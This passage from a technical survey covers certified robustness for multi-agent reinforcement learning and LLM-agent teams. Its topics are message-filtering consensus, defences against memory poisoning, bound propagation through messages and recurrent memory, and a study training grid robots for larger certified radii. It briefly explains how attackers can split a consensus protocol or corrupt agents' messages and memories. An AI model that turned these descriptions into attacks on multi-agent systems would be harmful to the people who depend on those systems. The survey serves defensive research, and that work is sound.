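Sun and colleagues also propose removing suspicious messages first. In one test, they ran the policy on each message alone and measured how far the resulting action was from the median. This distance distinguished the messages of two hacked agents from those of six honest ones. In the 30-agent team, removing one of the three corrupted messages would allow k to rise from 5 to 8. But if the filter removes an honest message instead, only 35 percent of the subsets with k = 8 are clean and the guarantee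 no longer holds.

### Information that only one teammate has

If only one of eight teammates knows that an aisle is blocked, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs of messages, too few for a certified decision. No choice of k solves this without giving up protection against corrupted messages, because any rule that lets one honest message overturn all the others would let one corrupted message do so too.

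Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, observed this cost in teams of five. AME gave some protection against attacks but performed poorly without them, which they attribute to its reliance on consensus. In one of their tasks, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs teammates to collect it, and they can learn the location only from messages. Some of the attacks also exceeded AME's limit, which for a team of five is one false message among the four each agent receives. Each message was corrupted with a set probability, and at a probability of 0.3, more than one of the four is false 35 percent of the time.

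ADMAC weighs each message by how reliable it seems given what the receiver has seen. An agent that has already searched a spot and found nothing can discount a message that the target is there. ADMAC did best overall in its paper's tests, but the evidence for it is empirical. It also struggles when a message contains information only the sender has, because the receiver has nothing to check it against.

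Voting on final answers cannot overcome a corrupted majority either. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for rules that treat all agents and all answers alike. Suppose four honest agents say "left" and five corrupted ones say "right". Such a rule must treat this the same way as five honest agents saying "right" and four corrupted ones saying "left", because the vote counts are identical. If it answers correctly more than half the time in the second case, it answers incorrectly more than half the time in the first.

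### Agents that have to act together

A team of three robots can fail even when each takes an action that honest messages support, for example if two start lifting a shelf while the third waits. In *IBGP*, Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested AME on tasks like this. They trained attackers to do as much damage as possible through messages, and reported how much of its attack-free performance each method kept. Their own method is a consensus protocol, which is a fixed procedure for agreeing on whether to act.

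| Task | Honest agents | Attackers | Agents needed together | AME | Consensus protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, one target | 4 | 1 | 2 | 62.4% | 96.1% |
| Predator-prey, two targets | 5 | 1 | 2 | 42.6% | 97.9% |
| Predator-prey, four targets | 20 | 2 | 2 | 79.3% | 100% |
| Predator-prey, one target | 20 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Hallway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6.3% | 96.7% |
| Hallway | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13.1% | 100% |
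| StarCraft II, joint attack | 4 | 1 | 3 | 92.9% | 98.4% |

AME did worst in Hallway, where agents have to reach a destination at the same time. The attackers were always a minority, so their number alone doesn't explain the failures. Mao and colleagues suggest that more than one action can have majority support, so an attacker can make some agents go and others wait by sending them different messages.

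The protocol uses several rounds of messages. Suppose lifting a shelf takes at least three robots and there is one attacker. In each round, a robot stays in only if it counts at least four "go" messages, including its own, but in the final decision it needs only three. If exactly three robots want to lift, the attacker can send "go" to two of them, so that the third drops out. If the final decision comes next, the attacker can send "go" to the remaining two again, so each counts three messages and they try to lift the shelf alone. If another round comes first, three messages are too few and both drop out safely.

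The attack succeeds only if it comes just before the decision, and a shared random source keeps the number of rounds secret until the end. Mao and colleagues prove that the probability of failure is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. If every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, this bound is 5 percent. The guarantee covers one decision on whether to act together, so the protocol suits only tasks with a definite target to agree on. The protocol also kept only 51.5 percent of its performance in another StarCraft II task, where waiting for teammates exposes agents to enemy fire. AME's training did not converge on that task.

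### Certified communication since 2025

Recent guarantees mostly concern teams of agents built on large language models. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, consider agents that exchange numbers between 0 and 1 until they agree on one. The attacker may alter any number of messages, but only slightly. Each agent applies randomized smoothing to the numbers it receives, and the usual formula gives a radius within which its model's most likely group of answers stays the same. An earlier method, *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), also allows any number of messages to change, but certifies lower bounds on action values rather than a radius.

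The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not quite match their procedure. The theorem concerns the most common group of answers, but the agent discards extreme values and averages the rest. If 60 percent of the answers are 0.1 and 40 percent are 0.9, discarding a tenth of the answers from each end and averaging the rest gives 0.4, which is in neither group.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) return to arbitrary changes by a minority of agents in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Their method, SecMAS, gives the same subtask to several agents, converts each written answer to a vector, and selects the answer most similar to a large enough group of the others. With two malicious agents in a group of ten, it reduced the success rate of every attack they tested, including those tailored to it, to nearly zero.

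The proof for SecMAS guarantees less than the experiments suggest. It assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one. With two malicious agents out of ten, it only guarantees that the final answer is within about 10 times the distance from the correct answer allowed for honest answers. Guaranteeing a similarity of just 0.5 to the correct answer with 95 percent confidence requires 95 percent of honest answers to have a similarity above 0.96. Answers with similar wording can also differ in important ways, such as giving a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5.

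*SMSR* (2026) applies the idea of random subsets to the stored memories of language-model agents. It first uses cryptographic signatures to exclude memories from unauthorised writers. The agent then answers the same question several times, each time using a different random selection of the remaining memories, and the majority answer is used. This second step also matters for robots, because a robot with a faulty sensor can put a valid signature on a false message.

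Other recent papers test defences without certifying decisions. *BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for unreliable agents in simulated traffic networks and states that it establishes no formal guarantee. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) reconstructs lost messages and screens out manipulated ones. In StarCraft II, its method recovered an average of 92.1 percent of the usual win rate when 90 percent of messages were lost.

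Two further studies also contain proofs, but these concern learning. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) proves that agents can learn the optimal values even when an attacker corrupts some of the links between them. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also filters out corrupted messages during training. In both, agents check the messages they receive against copies relayed through a neighbour. This can expose tampering on a single link but not a faulty sensor, because the robot sends the same false reading along every route and the copies agree.

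## What can bound propagation prove about several agents, including agents with memory?

Bound propagation can track how a sensor error in one robot's observation affects a teammate's action through a message, or the robot's own later actions through its memory. It can also cover small errors in every robot's readings at once, which majority voting over messages cannot. However, the ranges it computes tend to widen with every network, message and time step, so published proofs for teams cover only small networks and short periods.

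### From input ranges to a margin

Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, describes each input by a centre and a radius. If a layer computes z = Wx + b and its inputs have centres c and radii r, its outputs have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a range from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. Repeating these two steps for each layer gives a range for every Q-value.

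Directly bounding an action's margin over each alternative helps certify that action. Suppose a robot's "forward" action is worth 3h + 1 and "stop" is worth 2h, where the hidden unit h lies between 0 and 4. Bounded separately, the values range from 1 to 13 and from 0 to 8, and these ranges overlap. But their difference is h + 1, which is at least 1, so the robot always drives forward.

Interval propagation still ignores how hidden units vary together. Suppose an input x lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the margin is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5). Both units stay positive, so the margin is always exactly 0.5. Interval propagation bounds the first unit between 0.7 and 1.3 and the second between 0.2 and 0.8. This gives a lower bound of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 on the margin, so it can't prove that the margin is positive.

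Linear relaxations bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In this example, x cancels out and the lower bound is 0.5. The relaxation loses accuracy only at units whose input z can be either positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 3, the upper bound on ReLU(z) is the line 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, this bound is 0.75, while the true value is 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, but k such units can require 2ᵏ cases.

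*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared bound propagation tools with exact solvers on single-agent policies with sensor noise. Bound propagation consistently outperformed the exact solvers as the number of properties to check grew.

### Through a message to a teammate's action

Suppose robot A's distance reading can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, and bounds on A's network show that its message, a single number, then changes by at most 0.2. Robot B receives the message. With clean observations, B's margin for driving forward over stopping is 0.4. A change in the message can lower this margin by at most the same amount, and an error in B's own reading can lower it by another 0.05. The lower bound on B's margin is

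0.4 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

B therefore drives forward whatever the two errors are, as long as both stay within their limits.

Now suppose the message reaches B through a third robot, whose network doubles any deviation. The message that B receives can be off by 0.4, and the lower bound becomes

0.4 − 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.05.

The proof fails, but this does not show that B would stop, because the worst message and the worst reading may never occur together. If the message deviation is proportional to A's sensor error, the proof works with the relay for errors at A below 8.75 centimetres. Without the relay, it works for errors below 17.5 centimetres.

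The possible error also depends on how B combines its messages. If B adds up eight messages that can each be off by 0.2, the total can be off by 1.6, whereas the average can be off by only 0.2, no matter how many teammates B has.

Choosing messages from a short list helps here too, because it can stop the deviation from growing. If bounds on A's network show that A sends the same message for every permitted reading, the deviation is zero and stays zero through any number of relays. Otherwise, B's action must be checked for each message that A might send.

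*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) also reports that discrete messages make verification easier. Its method replaces each network with a decision tree that imitates it, because verifiers for single networks do not scale to communicating teams. A standard model checker then tests the trees for safety, one pair of agents at a time. The proof covers only the trees, which agree with the networks on 97.9 percent of decisions. If disagreements were independent, four robots would match their trees at every step of a 50-step run only 1.4 percent of the time.

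### Why ranges widen over time

Interval propagation can produce growing error bounds even for a robot that corrects its errors. Suppose a robot starts up to 10 centimetres from the centre of an aisle and steers back by half its offset at each step. After five steps it is within about 0.3 centimetres of the centre. Interval propagation treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it allows a robot 10 centimetres to the left to steer another 5 centimetres left. The bound on the offset therefore grows by half at each step and reaches about 76 centimetres after five.

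A zonotope avoids this by writing related quantities in terms of shared unknowns. The offset is 10β, where β lies between −1 and 1, and the correction is −5β, so the next offset is 5β. Even if the sensor has a new error of up to 2 centimetres at each step, the range shrinks towards 2 centimetres.

The same problem arises when one error reaches a robot by two routes. Suppose an error in A's message raises B's margin by up to 0.2 directly and lowers it by the same amount through a relay. The two effects cancel, but bounding them separately allows a total change of 0.4. Separate ranges make sense for errors in different sensors, because an attacker can usually choose each error independently. A certificate could be tighter if it assumed that every reading had the same error, as from a reflective floor, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who gives each sensor a different error.

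Knowing which agents communicate with each other can also tighten the ranges. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) studies networks that pass messages along the links of a graph, where an attacker can add or remove a limited number of links. In one example, taking the original links into account narrows a range from between −9 and 9 to between −4 and 9. This attack changes the links rather than the observations, but a team with fixed communication links could use the same kind of information.

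*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) propagates ranges through a whole team over time. Each agent's next range depends only on its own current range and those of its neighbours, so the method can solve one small problem per agent instead of one large problem for the team. For five vehicles driving in a line, solving the small problems took 21 seconds, while solving the large one took more than 11 hours and gave the same bounds. The main test covered nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds each.

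Storing a separate range for each vehicle loses some information about how the vehicles' states are related. The vehicles started at speeds between 19.95 and 20.05 metres per second, so the gap between two neighbours could change by up to 1 centimetre in the first step. Once the follower has adjusted to the leader, their speeds are related, but separate ranges still allow the two to drift apart.

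Gates and colleagues assume linear equations of motion, known exactly or to within a stated range. Their ranges cover uncertainty about where the vehicles start, not false sensor readings. To cover false readings, the calculation would add the sensor error to each controller's input while leaving the true state unchanged.

### A certificate for agents with memory

Ordinary action certificates do not cover a whole episode for agents with memory, because an attack can change an agent's memory without changing its current action. Bound propagation can extend the proof to the whole episode by keeping a range of possible values for each agent's memory.

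Every memory is correct at the start. At each step, the verifier checks that every robot keeps its usual action for all memories in its range and all observations within ε of the clean one. If the check succeeds, the joint action is unchanged, so the true state stays on the clean path. The verifier then propagates the memory and observation ranges through the recurrent network to get the next step's memory range. If the check succeeds at every step, no permitted attack can change any action in the episode. If the robots exchange messages, the check must also cover the range of possible messages.

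The averaging robot from the earlier example stops when its average, 0.8m_{t−1} + 0.2o_t, falls below 0.5 metres. If each reading can be off by up to 10 centimetres and the previous average was off by at most d centimetres, the new average is off by at most 0.8d + 2 centimetres. This bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, because 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The robot therefore keeps driving as long as its clean average stays above 0.6 metres, however long the attack lasts.

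A memory that adds up its inputs has no such limit. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) works through a small network with h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t) and inputs of 1 and 2, each with an error of up to 1. The memory lies between 0 and 2 after the first step and between 1 and 5 after the second. If the property requires a positive output, the network passes, but the range has already doubled in width from 2 to 4.

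### Temporal-logic verification

Linear temporal logic expresses requirements over time, such as "the robots never collide" or "robot A eventually reaches its shelf and stays there". *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks such requirements for teams of agents with memory. The method needs a piecewise-linear model of the environment. A successful proof covers every permitted starting state and every outcome the model allows.

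Their first algorithm propagates ranges for the environment and all the agents' memories together. They illustrate its weakness with a recurrent unit

z_t = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z_{t−1}),

where y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and z starts at 0. Since y₁ can never exceed y₂, z stays at 0. Interval propagation allows y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0, so its upper bound on z rises to 1, 2 and then 3. It can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three.

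The second algorithm is exact. It represents the two cases of each ReLU with a binary variable and gives all the equations to a mixed-integer solver, which proves the bound at both steps. The ranges from the first algorithm reduce the number of these variables, because a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative doesn't need one.

In the game Lunar Lander, ranges alone settled all three test cases at each of the first two steps and one of three at the third, each in at most 0.2 seconds. The remaining cases needed the exact solver. Using the ranges to simplify the equations cut the time for ten steps from 1,392–2,241 seconds to 396–553 seconds. An older method, which copies the recurrent network once for every step, reached the 10,000-second limit at the sixth step.

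Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement that has no time limit, but some of these requirements have short proofs. One way to prove such a requirement is to find a set of states and memories that the system can never leave, as with the 10-centimetre limit on the averaging robot's error. They used this technique to prove that one controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. The true equations of motion in these games are not piecewise linear, so the verifier used approximations. A proof about an approximation applies to the game itself only if the model accounts for the approximation error.

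The team experiments used two or four agents that move to landmarks on a plane. Every experiment needed the exact solver, and the time it took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The two requirements concerned only whether the first agent reaches a landmark, so they did not test for collisions. According to the paper, agents satisfied one requirement and failed the other. As printed, they satisfied the requirement to reach a landmark and stay there but failed the requirement to keep returning to a landmark. The first implies the second, so the two formulas are probably swapped.

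These agents observe the environment correctly, but the model could include an attacker who alters their observations. At each step, the environment would choose an error of up to ε for each sensor, store it as part of the state and add it to the observation. Messages could be modelled as actions that teammates observe one step later. The experiments include neither an attacker nor messages, so they don't measure how much these would slow the solver.

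*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a more precise set that keeps the connections between memory and current values. The method can also work backwards from a collision to find the starting states that lead to it. When an exact answer takes too much computation, users can limit the number of binary variables, and the method replaces the remaining ReLUs with linear relaxations. The method covers a single controller, and it replaces the physical system with a second recurrent network, so its proofs are about that network.

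### RNN-ProVe

RNN-ProVe, by Marzari and Marchesini, instead fixes the current state and observation and estimates how often an agent would misbehave across the different memories it could have at that point. In their main test, two agents must push a large box together, although each sees only the cell in front of it. An agent that reaches the box should push, but whether it does depends on what it remembers.

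Most combinations of values in a recurrent network's memory never occur in practice, so testing the policy on all of them would produce many failures that no real history could cause. Marzari and Marchesini therefore record pairs of states and memories during training and use them to train a feasibility classifier, which predicts whether an agent in a given state could have a given memory. Their method, RNN-ProVe, then draws random memories, keeps those the classifier accepts, and reports the percentage of these that lead the agent to misbehave.

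The table shows the results from the runs with the most samples, averaged over ten trained policies. "Without the classifier" means every random memory counted. The error margins have a stated confidence of 99 percent.

| Task | Agents | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 1 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 1 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
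| Navigation, 16×16 | 1 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 points |
| Box-pushing, 10×10 | 2 | Not reported | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| Box-pushing, 20×20 | 2 | Not reported | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

In both box-pushing tasks, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true rates could be zero, or as high as 2.9 and 3.9 percent. Each calculation took less than 0.05 seconds. A method based on linear bounds took almost four minutes on the smallest navigation task, where it found 1.43 percent, and ran out of time on the largest.

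Marzari and Marchesini use sampling because calculating the exact percentage is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. Earlier work showed how to build a neural network whose output is positive exactly when its input solves a given puzzle, so measuring the region of inputs that give positive outputs amounts to counting solutions. The same argument applies to a recurrent network after a single step if the agent's memory is treated as the input. The result concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out exact answers for small networks.

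The error margin is the sum of the classifier's error rate on test data, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error in the violation rate. For a margin of 5 points at 99.9 percent confidence, Marzari and Marchesini allow 1 point for the classifier's error rate and 2 points for each of the other two. This takes about 10,400 test examples for the classifier and the same number of accepted memories.

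The proof has a gap because errors on a small fraction of all candidate memories can be numerous relative to the memories the classifier accepts. In the 16×16 navigation task, the classifier was 98.36 percent accurate and accepted 127,015 of a million candidates. If it were equally accurate on these candidates, it would misclassify about 16,400 of them. In the worst case, all of these would be feasible memories that lead to a violation and that the classifier rejected. The true violation rate would then be about 12 percent, far outside the margin of 2.61 points around 0.79 percent.

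The percentage also gives every accepted memory equal weight, however often agents have it. An agent that almost always arrives at the box with the same memory could have a failure rate far above or below the estimate.

### Why a low violation rate is not a robustness certificate

RNN-ProVe does not cover worst-case observation perturbations. It assumes that the current observation is correct and that the memories come from histories the agent could experience without an attacker. If false readings make the averaging robot's memory 8.9 centimetres too low, that memory may never occur at that position in training. A perfect feasibility classifier would then reject it, and the estimate would leave out the memories that the attack creates. Even among feasible memories, a violation rate of 1 percent offers little protection if an attacker can steer the robot towards the memories that cause violations.

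The method also scores a team by its worst agent. In box-pushing, the box stops if one agent doesn't push, so the team can fail more often than either agent does. If ten agents each failed independently 1.7 percent of the time, at least one would fail 16 percent of the time. Teammates' memories are related because they come from the same episode, so checking each agent separately doesn't measure how often two failures coincide.

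In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still list teams and agents with memory as open challenges. None of the tools in their main comparison is specifically for teams, and most check one decision at a time. They ask when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety. For observation errors, the proof with memory ranges gives one sufficient condition, provided the team is safe without an attack. Marzari and colleagues do not discuss Hosseini and colleagues' method, which can check some team requirements directly when the environment is small and its equations are known.

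### Training networks that are easier to verify

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a bound-based certified training method for teams. In 2023, Gates and colleagues suggested using their bounds during training as future work. Ahmed's path-finding method trains a team with attacks and smoothing, not with provable bounds.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) trains single agents by passing a zonotope containing every permitted observation through the policy at each training step. The loss favours good actions and a narrow range of possible actions. Verifiers could then prove the agents safe for perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training.

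Tighter bounds do not always make better training losses. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods based on simple intervals still give the best certified results in image classification, even though the intervals are fairly loose. Networks trained this way generally perform much worse on clean images than ordinary networks do, so users must choose how much accuracy to give up for stronger guarantees.

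A training loss for a team could penalise wide message ranges as well as wide action ranges. In the relay example, reducing the third robot's amplification from 2 to 1 would raise the lower bound on B's margin from −0.05 to 0.15 without changing B's network. But a relay that reacts less to sensor errors may also react less to real changes in distance, and B may need information about those changes.

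## Can a team be trained to have larger certified radii?

Training can enlarge a team's certified radii, but the evidence comes from one small study. In May 2026, Ahmed trained four simulated robots to find paths on a shared grid. Adversarial training raised their mean certified radius from 0.088 to 0.139, and adding a loss that directly targets the radius raised it only to 0.141. Applying that loss after training raised the mean to 0.207 but left the robots much worse at their task, with fewer than 60 percent reaching their goals even without an attack. Success under the worst attack tested rose from 2.5 percent to 59.2 percent with adversarial training, and to 77.5 percent when the loss was part of that training. These success rates are empirical and were measured on a policy that the certificates do not cover. No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a team with a loss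 on its certified radii.

### Four robots with one policy

The robots move on 8×8 grids in which about a tenth of the cells are obstacles, and each has to reach its own goal within 64 steps. A robot sees the 5×5 cells around it as three layers of zeros and ones (75 inputs), which mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. At each step it can wait or move in one of four directions. The success rate is the share of robots that reach their goals in time.

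All four robots use the same neural network. Ahmed trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy. With clean observations, the plainly trained team succeeds 95.8 percent of the time.

### Adversarial training for a shared policy

The first method, Adv-PPO, replaces 30 percent of the observations in each training batch with attacked ones, computed against a frozen copy of the plainly trained network. When Ahmed instead attacked the network as it was learning, the network's choices became almost deterministic within a few iterations, so it could no longer explore.

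Adv-PPO also uses the state-adversarial regularizer of Zhang and colleagues. For each observation o, the algorithm searches for the permitted perturbation δ that most changes the policy's action probabilities, then penalises that change:

max over δ of KL(π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o + δ)).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Suppose a robot moves up with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. If the worst perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.23. If it changes them only to 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty is 0.01. The search can change each input by up to 0.15. The penalty starts at zero and grows early in training, so the robots learn the task first.

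A smoothness term that takes less compute makes the same comparison for one random perturbation of up to 0.08 per input. Finally, Ahmed keeps the version of the network that does best under attack on validation episodes, rather than the one with the highest clean reward.

Because the robots share a network, the regularizer trains it on every robot's observations, but it computes each robot's penalty separately. It therefore penalizes a changed action that blocks a teammate no more than a harmless one. The return bound that motivates the regularizer is also of little use for this team. Treating the joint action as a single agent's action makes the bound applicable, but with the discount factor of 0.95 used here, it is informative only if the joint action probabilities shift by less than about 5.2 percentage points. Because shifts can add up across robots, the limit for each robot is about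 1.3 points.

The regularizer does not produce certificates either, because its search takes only five gradient steps and may miss the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent with this kind of search. The agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but they could not certify any of its actions.

### A loss that targets the radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, introduced a training loss for image classifiers that enlarges the smoothing radius directly. Ahmed adds a version of it to Adv-PPO. For each observation, the algorithm runs the policy on four noisy copies with σ = 0.1, estimates the radius R(o) from the results, and adds the penalty

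max(0, 0.20 − R(o)).

The penalty is a hinge, so it is zero once the radius reaches 0.20, which requires a split of about 98 to 2 between the top two actions. Ahmed skips observations whose noisy copies lead to a different top action from the clean one, because penalising them made training unstable.

Zhai and colleagues point out that vote counts cannot train a network. The gradient is zero because a tiny change to the network's weights usually changes no votes. Zhai and colleagues instead average the action probabilities over the noisy copies. The formula in Ahmed's paper uses vote counts, which would give no training signal, so the code presumably averages probabilities too.

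Because the hinge uses averaged probabilities, it discourages exploration. Suppose a robot moves up with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 on every noisy copy. Noise doesn't change these probabilities, but they give a radius of only 0.025, so the hinge pushes the robot to move up more often. PPO needs some of that randomness to discover better actions. A policy that met the target at every observation would have an entropy, a measure of randomness, of at most about 0.24 nats, compared with 1.61 for five equally likely actions and less than 0.2 for the collapsed policy in the earlier experiment.

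Ahmed therefore gives the hinge a weight of only 0.05 and raises the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. With hinge weights of 0.30 or more, the policy became nearly deterministic within a few iterations. Training was also unstable when both losses shared one update. PPO limits the size of its own changes to the policy, but nothing limits the hinge, which can be much larger when the radius is small. For each batch, the algorithm now takes an ordinary Adv-PPO step, then a small step on the hinge alone.

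Zhai and colleagues used weights of 4 and 12 on one set of images, at least 80 times as large as the weight here. Weights in such different settings are not directly comparable, but this hinge may be too weak to enlarge the radii much.

### Results on the grid

Ahmed tested each team in 21 attack settings. Ten used the network's gradients, with two methods at five attack sizes each. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and PGD takes ten smaller ones. The other eleven settings imitated sensor faults with random noise, flipped inputs or missing layers. Each setting had 30 episodes, or 120 robots in total.

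| Training | Clean success | Mean under attack | Worst setting | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with hinge | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Plain PPO, hinge afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adv-PPO, hinge afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

In its worst attack setting, the plainly trained team got 3 of 120 robots to their goals. The Adv-PPO team got 71 to their goals in its own worst setting, which may have been a different attack. Without an attack, the two teams' results differed by one robot.

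The row for Adv-PPO with the hinge averages three runs, which scored 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 percent in their worst settings. All three beat Adv-PPO, but the hinge may not be the reason. The runs started from a finished Adv-PPO network and trained it for another 50,000 steps, with more attacked observations and the larger entropy bonus, and Ahmed did not run the same extra training without the hinge. The mean radius rose by only 0.002, far less than the standard deviation of 0.016 between runs, so it is no evidence that the hinge worked as intended.

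Ahmed also reports that the hinge raised average success under attack by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval reflects variation between attack settings, not between training runs. All three runs started from the same network.

### Larger radii, worse robots

The last two rows of the table come from applying the hinge after training instead of during it. Ahmed recorded the paths of a trained team (the teacher), then trained a student network on those recordings to have a large radius. With an Adv-PPO teacher, the student learned the recordings almost perfectly and the mean radius rose to 0.207, the largest in the study, but clean success fell from 96.7 to 57.5 percent. In the worst attack setting, one robot in 120 reached its goal.

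Ahmed attributes this to the student reaching situations that the teacher never did. Suppose each robot departs from the teacher's choice on 1 percent of steps. Over 64 steps, the chance that at least one of the four robots does so is 92 percent. The team is then in an arrangement that may not appear in the recordings. If it doesn't, training has not taught the robots what to do there, and they make further mistakes. Including the hinge in PPO training avoids this gap because the hinge then uses observations from the robots' own current behaviour.

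The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the student also lost the reward signal, which could have corrected bad choices. The hinge cannot correct them, because it favours consistent actions whether or not they are good. One could test the explanation by letting the student choose the actions, recording what the teacher would have done in each new situation, and training the student on those records. If success recovered without any reward signal, the missing situations would be the likely cause.

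A large radius does not in itself require a worse policy on this grid. Any two different clean observations differ by 1 in at least one input, so a policy can keep its action fixed within 0.207 of each clean observation and still react to every real change in what is observed.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* how a bad classifier can have a large mean certified radius. Noise never changes the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so its mean radius can be as large as the number of samples allows. On the grid, a team that always waits would deliver nothing but get the maximum radius, which is about 0.22 with Ahmed's 500 samples. The student's 0.207 is 94 percent of that maximum.

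### What a mean radius of 0.141 covers

The certificates apply only to a smoothed version of each policy. Smoothing any of the policies cut clean success to about 65 percent, leaving about a third of the robots short of their goals. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing, so the team that succeeds 95 percent of the time has no certificate, and uses the radius only to check how smooth the policies are.

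Even for the smoothed version, the radius is small compared with the attacks. If an attacker changes all 75 inputs equally, a radius of 0.141 allows a change of only 0.141/√75 ≈ 0.016 per input, while one of the main attacks changes each input by up to 0.20. At full strength, that attack has a length of 1.73, and no training method could have certified against it here because the maximum radius is 0.22. With 500 samples, reaching 1.73 would require σ of at least 0.79, which is enough noise to push about a quarter of the zeros and ones past the halfway point between them.

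The mean also does not show the smallest radii, which limit the certificate for a joint action. Suppose each robot's radius is 0.22 at half of its observations and 0.06 at the other half, independently of its teammates. The mean is 0.14, but all four robots have the larger radius at only 6 percent of steps. At the other 94 percent, the joint action is certified only for errors of up to 0.06 per robot.

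Training can raise the mean radius without helping at those steps. According to Sun, Mao and colleagues, raising one vote share from 99 to 99.9 percent adds as much to the mean as raising another from zero to 76 percent. They found that the methods they compared raised the mean radius of image classifiers by making easy images more robust and hard images less robust. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares. For a team, the share of steps at which every robot's radius exceeds a given size would be more useful than the mean.

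### How close the attacks came to the worst case

The attack results are hard to reconcile. Ahmed reports that a single FGSM step of size 0.20 cuts the plainly trained team's success to 2.5 percent. PGD searches the same set of perturbations more thoroughly, yet with ten steps and five random starting points it reduced success much less.

| Training | PGD, size 0.20 | PGD, size 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
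| Plain PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO with hinge | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The three methods rank in the same order as before, but at size 0.20 the best one leads plain training by only 10 points, compared with 75 in the headline result. If the FGSM figure is right, the longer search missed perturbations that nearly always stop the team, and it may have missed similar ones for the other two teams. Ahmed acknowledges that the results may not be the true worst case.

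One possible reason is that both attacks try to change each robot's action, not to stop the team. The more thorough search may find perturbations that make a robot abandon its usual action with greater certainty, but for a harmless alternative. The attacker's aim can make a large difference. In a simulated walking task, Zhang and colleagues found that an undefended agent averaged a reward of 4,469 under an attack designed to change its actions as much as possible, but only 914 under one guided by a learned estimate of future reward. An agent trained with their regularizer averaged 4,756 and 2,606 under the same two attacks.

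The attacks also perturb each robot's observations without considering what its teammates see. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that makes teammates' observations inconsistent, for example about the position of an object they must surround. Ahmed did not test the robots against this kind of attack.

This task has a simple defence that needs no training. Every clean input is 0 or 1, so an attack of size 0.30 can raise a 0 to at most 0.3 or lower a 1 to at least 0.7. Rounding each input to the nearest whole number restores the clean observation exactly. The plainly trained team would keep its 95.8 percent success under any FGSM or PGD attack smaller than 0.5, with certainty and without voting. Ahmed excluded any processing between sensor and policy to see what training alone could do. Rounding would not repair flipped inputs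 or missing layers, and it would not help with a distance sensor, whose readings can take any value.

### Training the policy that has the certificate

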